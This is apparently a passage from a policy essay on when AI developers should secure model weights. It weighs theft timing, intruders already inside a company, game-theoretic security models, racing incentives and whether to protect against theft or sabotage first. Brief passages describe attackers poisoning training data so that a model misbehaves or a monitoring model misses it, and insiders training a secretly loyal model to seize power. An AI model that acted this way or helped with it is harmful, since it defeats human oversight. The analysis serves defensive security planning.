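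His expectation that the leading American laboratories would pull far ahead of open-weight models as they stopped publishing their methods has held up less well. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the gap at about six months and describes it as stable for several years. So the harm from stealing a particular model does not stay high for long. In the formula, H(t) has to be the harm from stealing the best model available in month t, and it keeps rising only because developers keep replacing that model with a better one.

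Aschenbrenner also thought protecting algorithmic insights was more urgent than protecting weights, because a method stolen in 2024 could still improve a model trained in 2027. Stealing insights therefore does harm earlier in a model's history, so delaying their protection loses more of the benefit. He warned that important breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, and there is no public evidence of how much leaked.

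He took some comfort that China did not yet seem to be making its greatest possible effort, because American companies then only had to improve their security faster than China increased its spying. This supports starting with quick measures and building up, but it is less comforting now that American agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation campaigns. That suggests the government understands what the models are worth, though it doesn't prove that China is making a top-priority attempt to steal weights.

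### Security that arrives just after the theft

The smooth curves in the first table may make a delay look too safe, because a thief can wait for the right model. For example, a company with weak security might develop a model, mainly for commercial reasons, that makes AI research ten times as fast, and China might steal it immediately. Even if the American government then secured the company and every later model was safe, China's research would be much faster, so the United States would hurry to build AI far more capable than people to stay ahead.

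The theft in *AI 2027* follows much the same course. If strong security had been ready a few months earlier, the United States would have had a larger lead and a better negotiating position, even though the change would hardly show on a graph of the company's security over ten years.

A constant theft rate cannot represent this, because the thief's effort depends on what there is to steal. Suppose instead that, once the research model exists, China has a 50 per cent chance of stealing it each month. If security arrives two months later, there is a 75 per cent chance that China already has the model. Even perfect security could then keep that model from China only in the remaining 25 per cent of cases, although it would still protect later models.

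If progress is fast, weak security seems unlikely to force a company to pause at this point, because the company and its government would both have strong reasons to carry on and improve security as they went. Such a pause could be good for safety, but it might also come at the wrong time. A company would learn more from pausing once it had a secure model that could do much of the safety research. Pausing earlier, to build rooms and replace chips, would use up some of its lead before safety researchers had that model to help them.

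A company could instead delay the model until its security was ready. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommends securing the weights before developing even more powerful models. It also recommends that companies forecast what their next models will be able to do and test for dangerous abilities before staff use a model widely. In the example above, if the company postponed its research model for two months, China could not steal it during the two months when it would have been most exposed. The company would lose two months of its lead, far less than it might lose from a successful theft.

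The proposed "state-proof" standard would leave a top-priority Chinese operation with about a 0.4 to 0.9 per cent chance of stealing the weights each month. The value of r depends on how high that chance was before. If the same operation would have a 5 per cent chance each month against today's defences, or 71 per cent over two years, the standard corresponds to an r of 0.81 to 0.91. If today's chance is only 1 per cent a month, r is between 0.07 and 0.56. A developer whose weights are already hard to steal therefore gains much less from meeting the standard, and the 80 per cent effectiveness in the examples is plausible only if states could steal a developer's weights fairly easily now.

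The standard also leaves considerable risk. In the example where the harm starts at $10 billion and doubles every 4 months, it reaches $640 billion after two years. A theft rate of 0.4 per cent would then still mean more than $2.5 billion of expected harm a month.

### Intruders who are already inside

We have assumed so far that late security, once in force, works as well as early security. It can work less well if an attacker already has a hidden foothold, such as a stolen administrator's key, a secret change to software, or an agreement with an employee. Stronger defences against new intruders may do nothing about these.

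Suppose that security that starts in month 0 would stop 80 of every 100 thefts, but security that starts in month 12 would stop only 50, because thieves would commit the other 30 using access they already had. If the harm doubles every 4 months, early security prevents 0.8 × 63 = 50.4 units of harm and late security prevents 0.5 × 56 = 28. The 12-month delay loses 44 per cent of the benefit, four times as much as before. If the harm stays level, the loss rises from 50 per cent to 69 per cent.

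The formula counts harm in the month when the thief copies the weights, but the thief may have broken in much earlier. A spy agency that gets into a company's systems in month 3 can leave the current model alone to avoid the risk of detection, then take a far better one in month 20. Part of the harm from the month 20 theft is then due to poor security in month 3, which weakens the argument for delaying security while models are fairly harmless.

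States are capable of such patience, as the SolarWinds attack showed. *Situational Awareness* reports that the unknown software flaws attackers exploit take seven years to detect on average. *FlipIt* (Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) quotes a US National Security Agency official who said the agency assumes intruders are already inside parts of its systems. If the NSA has to assume this, an AI company probably should too. The investor Marc Andreessen went further and assumed that China was downloading all of the American laboratories' research and code every night, but he gave no evidence.

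The drop from 0.8 to 0.5 may be too pessimistic, because defenders can look for intruders. If they find and remove half of the remaining footholds every six months after the security arrives, the 12-month delay loses about 25 per cent of the benefit. Most of the harm in this example comes near the end of the two years, by which time the defenders have removed three quarters of the footholds.

A company can do better by moving its weights into a new facility than by improving the old one while an intruder still has access. New machines with new keys would shut out someone who had only an old password, but not a corrupt employee who moved with the company or an intruder who had secretly changed software that the company copied across. The company would have to check its employees and software before the move, so the build time has to include those checks.

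A foothold also lets an attacker sabotage models. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that sabotage may be easier than theft even at a company with very strong security. Limits on outgoing data make it hard to remove terabytes of weights, but a company has to bring in large amounts of data for training. An attacker could hide material in that data that makes a model behave badly, or that stops a monitoring model from noticing when it does. The formula leaves out sabotage, so it understates the value of keeping intruders out early.

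### What can formal models of security tell us?

Economists and computer scientists studied when to invest in security before anyone asked that question about AI weights. Much of their work assumes that the victim can recover from a breach, so it needs some changes before it applies to the theft of weights.

The standard starting point is a 2002 model by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, in which a company chooses how much to spend on security. More spending lowers the chance of a breach, but each extra dollar helps less than the last. In a wide range of cases, the company should spend at most about 37 per cent of the loss it would expect without the investment. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) points out that the model covers only a single period, so a company cannot use it to decide when to spend.

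The 37 per cent limit also depends on the assumption that attackers do not respond to defences. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), Ebel and Mitra added an attacker who does respond. They found that following the original model generally leads to too little spending, and that spending as much as the whole potential loss can be rational. The people most likely to steal weights choose their targets carefully, so the 37 per cent rule is a poor guide here.

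#### Waiting for better information

In 2003 Gordon, Loeb and William Lucyshyn showed that a company may gain by delaying a security investment until it knows how serious the threat is. In their example, which Gordon and colleagues retell in the 2015 report, a company can hire security consultants for the rest of the year for a nonrefundable fee of $1 million. The consultants will save it either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal probability, and after one month the company will know which.

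If the company hires them immediately, it expects to save 12 × $120,000 = $1.44 million, or $440,000 after the $1 million fee. If it waits a month, it will hire them only if the savings turn out to be high, which has a probability of one half. It would then save 11 × $200,000 = $2.2 million, or $1.2 million after the fee, so the expected value of waiting is $600,000. That is $160,000 more than hiring immediately. The advantage of waiting is larger when the threat is more uncertain and when the company is less able to recover its spending.

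Spending on a specially built room is hard to reverse because the room would be hard to sell, and a theft of AI weights is irreversible too. The first consideration seems to support delaying expensive security while the threat is very uncertain, and the second supports acting sooner. If a high threat also brings a 1 per cent chance of a theft in the first month that the consultants would have prevented, the expected loss outweighs the company's $160,000 advantage from waiting once the theft would cost more than $32 million (0.5 × 0.01 × $32 million = $160,000), which is a very small loss for a frontier model.

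The example differs from an AI company's situation in two other ways. The consultants start work as soon as they have a contract, but the strongest protection for weights takes years to put in place. The company in the example also learns the truth by waiting a month, while an AI company could wait a year and still not know whether a state had already stolen its weights.

Better information can be a reason to act sooner. In the 2015 report, Gordon and colleagues suppose that the company joins a group whose members tell one another about attacks. It can then predict with 85 per cent accuracy whether its savings will be high. It hires the consultants immediately if it predicts high savings and waits otherwise. This plan is worth $646,000, or $46,000 more than always waiting. AI companies could get a similar benefit by sharing records of attempted thefts, including those that failed.

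Companies often wait until they have been breached before spending more on security. Gordon and colleagues studied four that had suffered major breaches, Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase, and found that such firms immediately and significantly increased their security spending. Target brought forward a planned investment of about $100 million in safer payment cards. This was still useful, because Target could replace its cards and would have customers to protect the next year. An AI company that increased its security after a theft would protect its next model, but the thief would still have the stolen one.

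Waiting to see whether security is needed works best for measures that a company can add quickly and might not need, such as moving researchers into isolated rooms. It works badly for slow measures, such as building those rooms. Building them early gives the company the option to use them later, while a company that waits until it is certain it needs them may not have time to build them.

#### An attacker who reacts

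Majumdar and Chavan describe a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a choice and the other sees it and responds. The defender first decides how much to spend on finding flaws and on repairing the damage after an attack. The attacker then decides how hard to search for a flaw. If the attacker finds one before the defender does, the attacker profits and the defender loses until the repair is finished.

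Spending on repair can greatly shorten a compromise in this game. In one numerical case, a defender who could pay for faster repair as well as better searching reduced the expected length of a compromise from 0.58 to 0.25 units of time, though the chance of a compromise stayed at 58 per cent. Majumdar and Chavan chose their numbers for illustration and did not fit them to real attacks.

Halving the length of a compromise helps a company whose chatbot is leaking customers' data, but it would achieve almost nothing for model weights once the thief had a full copy, because the harm would no longer depend on how soon the company repaired its systems. Faster repair would therefore not make a 58 per cent chance of compromise any less disastrous.

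We can adapt the game by giving the attacker a fixed prize, V, for stealing the weights. Let m be the rate at which the defender finds flaws, and set the cost and productivity of the attacker's search to 1. Solving the game in the same way shows that the attacker's chance of success is 1 − √(m/V), or zero if m is at least V. If m is 1 and V is 4, the chance is 50 per cent. If the next model is worth four times as much and the defences stay the same, the chance rises to 75 per cent. To bring it back to 50 per cent, the defender has to find flaws four times as fast.

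So if a model's value to a thief doubles every 4 months, the defences have to improve at the same pace to maintain the constant theft rate that most of the examples above assume. A developer that doesn't improve its defences should expect more thefts as well as more harmful ones. The adapted game is crude, since a thief who bribes an employee doesn't need to find a software flaw, and attackers cannot see most of a company's defences. But it gives a reason to plan security for the models a company will have when the security work is finished, which may be far more tempting targets than the ones it has at the start.

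#### Taking back control

Van Dijk and colleagues' *FlipIt* is a game about stealthy intrusions, in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of something like a password or a server. Either can take control at any time by making a move, but neither knows who has control until they move. For the defender, a move might mean changing the password or reinstalling the server's software. Moves take money or effort, so each player tries to stay in control for as much of the time as possible with few moves.

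If both players move at regular intervals, the one whose moves take more resources gains nothing on balance. A defender whose moves take few enough resources can move so often that the attacker gives up. But if the attacker can learn when the defender last moved, a regular schedule lets the attacker strike just after each move. Van Dijk and colleagues show that a defender can remove this advantage by moving at random times.

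The game does not fit the weights themselves, because only one player can control the resource at a time, while both the company and the thief have the model after a theft. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), which adds insiders to the game, also lets only one player have control at a time.

*FlipIt* does fit the stage when an intruder has access and is still copying the weights. Suppose the defender resets all access every 10 days, and an attacker breaks in once every 40 days, at a random moment. Each break-in lasts 5 days on average, so the attacker has access 12.5 per cent of the time. A one-terabyte file takes about 93 days to copy at 1 megabit per second, so the attacker would need 93 ÷ 0.125 = 744 days, or about two years, to copy it all.

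By then that model's exposure period would probably be over, and the attacker would have spent two years getting an old model. Without the limit on outgoing data, the attacker could copy the file during the first break-in, and the resets would achieve nothing. The limit and the resets are therefore worth much more together than apart. Both have to be in force before the copying starts, because a reset cannot recover data already stolen.

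## Could stronger security raise the risk?

Few people who study AI risk dispute the assumption behind early security, that every prevented theft is a gain. 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025) describes information security as a rare AI issue that "unifies everyone". But a minority thinks that secure weights could speed up a race, make rivals more suspicious or put too much power in a few hands. Others accept the goal of preventing theft but doubt it is worth the cost.

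### Would secure weights speed up a race?

*Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that each improvement in security makes racing to build AGI more attractive. If anyone could easily steal any model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, so only a philanthropist would pay for it. If nobody could steal a model, whoever built AGI first could dominate everyone else, so companies and countries would have a huge incentive to race. Stronger security also makes losing the race worse, because the loser can no longer hope to steal the winner's model.

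Suppose a country gains G by winning the race rather than losing it, but gains nothing if the loser steals the winner's model. If the chance of theft is q, the country's expected gain from winning is (1 − q)G. Security that cuts q from 80 to 20 per cent raises that expected gain from 0.2G to 0.8G, so the country has four times as much reason to race.

The reply is that companies build models mainly to sell them, and the chance of theft hardly deters them. If a company also expects a commercial gain C that a thief cannot take away, its total expected gain is C + (1 − q)G. When C is five times G, the same improvement in security raises this total from 5.2G to 5.8G, about 12 per cent. Banerjee argues that a thief would struggle to win the developer's customers, which suggests that theft leaves most of C intact.

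Investors' behavior supports the reply. *Hot Take* itself calls it puzzling that OpenAI raised $40 billion in one funding round when states could almost certainly steal its models. Companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot keep training new models even though they publish their weights, which leaves nothing to steal.

This evidence is weaker for governments. A government that pays for a project to gain a military lead has a large G and a small C, so security could affect its decision much more. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists weight theft as one reason the winner of a race may not gain a decisive advantage, and concludes that we should modestly lower our estimate of the value of racing. It acknowledges that AI developers might improve their security enough to prevent such theft, which would remove this reason.

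*Should there be just one western AGI project* argues that making theft harder probably reduces racing. The United States has less incentive to race when its lead over China is larger, and it has to discount that lead for the chance of theft. If it is 12 months ahead and there is a 50 per cent chance that a theft wipes out the lead, its expected lead is 6 months. Security that cuts the chance to 10 per cent raises the expected lead to 10.8 months.

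Stronger security can have both effects at once, calming the leader while giving the country behind it more reason to worry. The second effect is likely to be stronger if the country behind has enough chips to catch up by working faster. If it doesn't, it can do little except try to slow the leader down, by negotiation or force.

The racing objection applies to security in general and has little to do with its timing. If governments will eventually insist on extreme security for the most powerful models, the prize for winning will be the same whether companies start securing their models early or late. An early start mainly affects who gets copies before then. Some people doubt that such security will ever come, because states can break into almost anything that runs on modern computers. If they are right, better security will not create the extreme case in which racing is most tempting.

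The objection also applies only to theft by a rival in the race. Keeping a model away from a terrorist group does not make it more valuable for the United States to beat China. *Hot Take* leaves misuse out of its argument but acknowledges that the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about misuse.

### Would secrecy make rivals assume the worst?

Suppose two countries have equally good models, but each thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other is well ahead. If falling behind would be a disaster, each works faster as a precaution, notices that the other has sped up, and speeds up again. Countries with nuclear weapons have a similar problem, which they can reduce by letting each other count their warheads. On this view, a country that can steal its rival's model can at least find out how capable that model is, and the most stable arrangement might be for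 the major powers to have access to each other's models.

Economic theory supports the part of this argument about information. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two firms developing a technology that might destroy them both. Each can stop for good at any time, and once the risk is high enough, each would rather stop if the other does too. Both always stop eventually if each would find out quickly enough that its rival had stopped, but if finding out takes too long, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

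In a second model, firms can slow down, pause and start again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume that safety research advances at a steady speed and that the danger comes from capabilities getting ahead of it. They find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time. If one firm pauses while the other secretly works at full speed, the cheat can gain six months of research before its rival responds if its progress stays hidden for six months, but only one month if it stays hidden for one.

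Theft is a poor way to get this information, however. In both models, a firm needs to know what its rival is doing now, but a stolen copy shows only what the rival had on the day of the theft. A thief also tries to keep the victim from finding out, whereas a count of warheads can calm both countries because each knows what the other has learned. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in simulated AI races, and that it often surprised players near the end.

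A more basic difference is that stealing a rival's model gives the thief the model itself, whereas counting a rival's warheads provides only information. The thief can use the model to build better ones, but owning more warheads hardly helps a country make them faster. Extra warheads also add almost nothing once a country has several thousand, while a country that chose not to use a stolen model to improve its AI might find that its rival had gained a huge advantage. Defenders of the comparison reply that chips may matter more than weights, so a theft would not make the two sides equal. If so, the theft would do less harm, but the thief would also learn less from the weights about who was ahead.

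A country could instead let its rival use a model through a controlled interface while keeping the weights. It would be hard to prove that the interface leads to the country's best model and that nobody has weakened that model before the rival uses it. Inspectors and published test results could help, and companies can already share some information about a secret model without releasing it, as Anthropic did with Model 2. Spies may also help the rival check, since a spy can memorise a model's test scores without having to get terabytes past a limit on outgoing data.

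In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh also suppose that each firm suspects its rival of being a "crazy type" that will never stop. When the firms trust each other moderately, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop. Stopping early becomes stable again only once detection is faster still. Two countries with a weak inspection scheme might therefore each wait for the other to stop first.

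Some strategists hope that the threat of sabotage will prevent a race. Under *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, a country that seemed close to building a dominant AI could expect its rivals to disable the project. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that this requires countries to observe each other's progress reliably, which is harder than the proposal's supporters acknowledge. Strong security would make that progress even harder to observe, and might also prevent the sabotage.

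But vulnerable countries might not hold back. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, discussed the idea in a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He thought countries that feared sabotage might go ahead anyway, because they would expect their rivals to take the same risk. He also suggested that a country with a big lead may find it easier to negotiate a slowdown than one in a close race, where whoever breaks the deal could win.

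This objection is a reason not to hide what a model can do, and a company can guard the weights without hiding that. It is most serious when only one side is secure, because the less secure side then has to guess what its rival's models can do, while the rival can see into its laboratories. Securing weights early could even help, since countries would have longer to test ways of checking on each other before much depended on those checks.

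### Would security put too much power in one place?

If strong security is expensive, a government may want to merge the leading companies into one guarded project. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that competition between countries pushes toward closer state involvement and consolidation, which governments justify as "security".

Tom and Rose think a single project would be dangerous even if it kept its weights safe. No competitor would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would be under less pressure to sell its best models, so everyone else would have only weaker ones. Somebody inside might also train a model to be secretly loyal to a small group, and few outsiders could find out. At worst, the group could use the model to take over the government and never give up power.

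Having more projects looks better if AI is unlikely to be misaligned, people are likely to use it for coups or invasions, and a slight lead does not make an attack much easier. The seventeen-month thought experiment is more worrying if these conditions don't hold, because each extra project might then rush and build an AI it can't control. Theft would matter less if an AI that could do nearly all AI research still needed an enormous amount of compute to become catastrophic, since few thieves have that much.

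Even someone who wants more AI projects should not want theft to create them, because theft gives the model to whoever is best at stealing. That may be a foreign spy agency with no interest in protecting democracy in the victim's country. A government that wants to spread power can instead keep several developers in business, or let many companies adapt a model and sell access to it.

One project might not be much more secure than several. Suppose each of five companies has a 4 per cent chance a year of losing its weights. If the chances are independent, there is about an 18 per cent chance each year that at least one company loses them. A single project with the same defences would have a 4 per cent chance, but it would be a more attractive target. If attackers tried so much harder that its risk quadrupled to 16 per cent, most of the benefit would be gone. Tom and Rose expect a merger to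 provoke more serious and earlier attacks, and point out that a very large project would have more staff and buildings to protect.

They see no reason in principle why the American government could not provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them, though they say they are not experts on this. Their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, but they are very uncertain. Even a partnership between government and companies would carry some risk. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* argues that the government probably has to be involved, because companies lack the right incentives and some of the expertise, but that its involvement brings its own dangers.

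So the danger comes from merging companies for the sake of security, and a merger is less likely if several of them prepare early. A government that discovers during an emergency that every company is insecure has a strong reason to take them over. If only one company is secure, the government may give that company all its most sensitive work, which would also concentrate power.

### What does security slow down?

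In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, calls people "security doomers" if they think that sophisticated states can steal any AI system, or that stopping them would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He disagrees with them but thinks their view is reasonable.

Security harms an AI company mainly by slowing its work. If fewer employees can use a model's weights, those without access may contribute less. If teams keep their methods secret from each other, fewer people can spot the solution to a problem. Researchers who find the rules too annoying may join a competitor or leave the country. Extreme measures could destroy the advantage they are meant to protect, for example if a company lost its foreign researchers because of a rule requiring security clearances.

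Brundage wrote that no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A company with a three-month lead that halves the speed of its research loses the lead in six months, but if it slows down by 10 per cent, the lead lasts two and a half years. Companies can therefore take many modest security measures without quickly losing their lead, but not a drastic one that their competitors don't take.

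Stronger security can also slow safety research. Researchers who study how a model works internally need access to its internals, not just its answers, and outsiders who want to check a company's claims may wait longer for access or never get it. If the rules slow all research equally, a company racing its competitors may cut its safety work first. That would undermine a policy meant partly to give safety researchers more time.

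Brundage's solution is to concentrate strong security on weights, which almost nobody needs to handle directly. He thinks keeping most algorithmic secrets would be too burdensome. He proposes the same kinds of control as RAND and the SL5 Task Force, such as limits on what leaves the data centre, but a company could make them stricter for its most sensitive models and looser for the rest.

Brundage compares weights to the private keys that make secure websites possible. Some of these keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet organisations routinely protect them while billions of people rely on them every day. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a key fits in a small tamper-resistant device, while a frontier model has to run on many chips. He acknowledges that confidential computing was not yet ready for models of that size.

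Brundage also thinks companies should share the cost. Suppose a secure chip feature costs $500 million to develop and would be worth $200 million to each of five companies. None would pay for it alone, although together they would gain twice what it cost. He suggests that governments support the research and give chip makers tax credits for finishing it sooner. Governments and philanthropists could also fund free, well-documented software that shows companies how to let employees use and adapt a model without being able to copy it. Similarly, countries with better controls on their nuclear weapons already help others secure their stockpiles, because almost nobody gains when a bomb is stolen.

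The objection that strict security slows a company down is strongest when a single company adopts strict rules before its models need them. It is much weaker against developing security technology early, which makes the rules less disruptive once they apply, or against rules that slow all competitors equally.

### Are weights the right thing to protect first?

Karnofsky once argued that information security could be the issue that decides humanity's future. He still thinks the theft of weights would be very bad, but in the 2025 interview he doubted that companies should put preventing theft ahead of preventing sabotage. He asked listeners to imagine ten companies with similar models. If three of them make theft impossible, a state can steal from one of the other seven, so the world is hardly any safer. But if three of them are protected against sabotage, they still have models that people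 can trust even after a state sabotages the other seven.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference could be. Suppose a state tries to steal models from all ten companies, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of stopping it. The chance that all ten stop it is about 0.1 per cent, and making three of them perfectly secure raises this to 0.8 per cent. Even if each company had a 90 per cent chance of stopping the theft, the state would still get at least one model about 65 per cent of the time. If the state instead tries to sabotage the models, and each company again has a 50 per cent chance of stopping it, making three perfectly secure raises the expected number of undamaged models from 5 to 6.5.

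A company that is protected against sabotage can tell customers that its model is safer to rely on. Karnofsky thinks this could shift business and influence towards more secure companies. Protection against theft offers customers less than protection against sabotage does.

This argument depends on the ten models being about equally useful to the thief. When one company is clearly ahead, protecting its weights keeps the best model from the thief even if every other company is careless. This matters most when only the newest model can do what the thief wants, as in AISI's tests of Astra. The benefit lasts only until a less secure company catches up, but that may take a few months, which can be most of a model's exposure period. A company that acts first can also make it easier for others to follow. Karnofsky himself says a leading company can reduce risk by developing cheap safety measures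 that its competitors then adopt.

He would benefit personally if Anthropic could safely put off some very expensive protection, because he works there and his wife is its president and a co-founder. But his argument does not depend on trusting him, and he does not propose doing less about security overall. He has also worried that Anthropic's focus on a few measures for protecting weights, such as limits on outgoing data, may have led it to neglect duller improvements that help against many kinds of attack.

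His doubt applies mainly to one company tightening weight security on its own when its rivals have equally capable models. It would largely disappear if every leading developer had to meet the same standard. In the meantime, many measures help against both theft and sabotage, including vetting staff, requiring a second person to approve sensitive actions, and searching for intruders. But limiting outgoing data does little against sabotage, and checking training data for hidden tampering does nothing to stop theft. A company that can do only one of these soon has a better reason to choose the limit if its model has a dangerous capability that all models with weaker protection lack.
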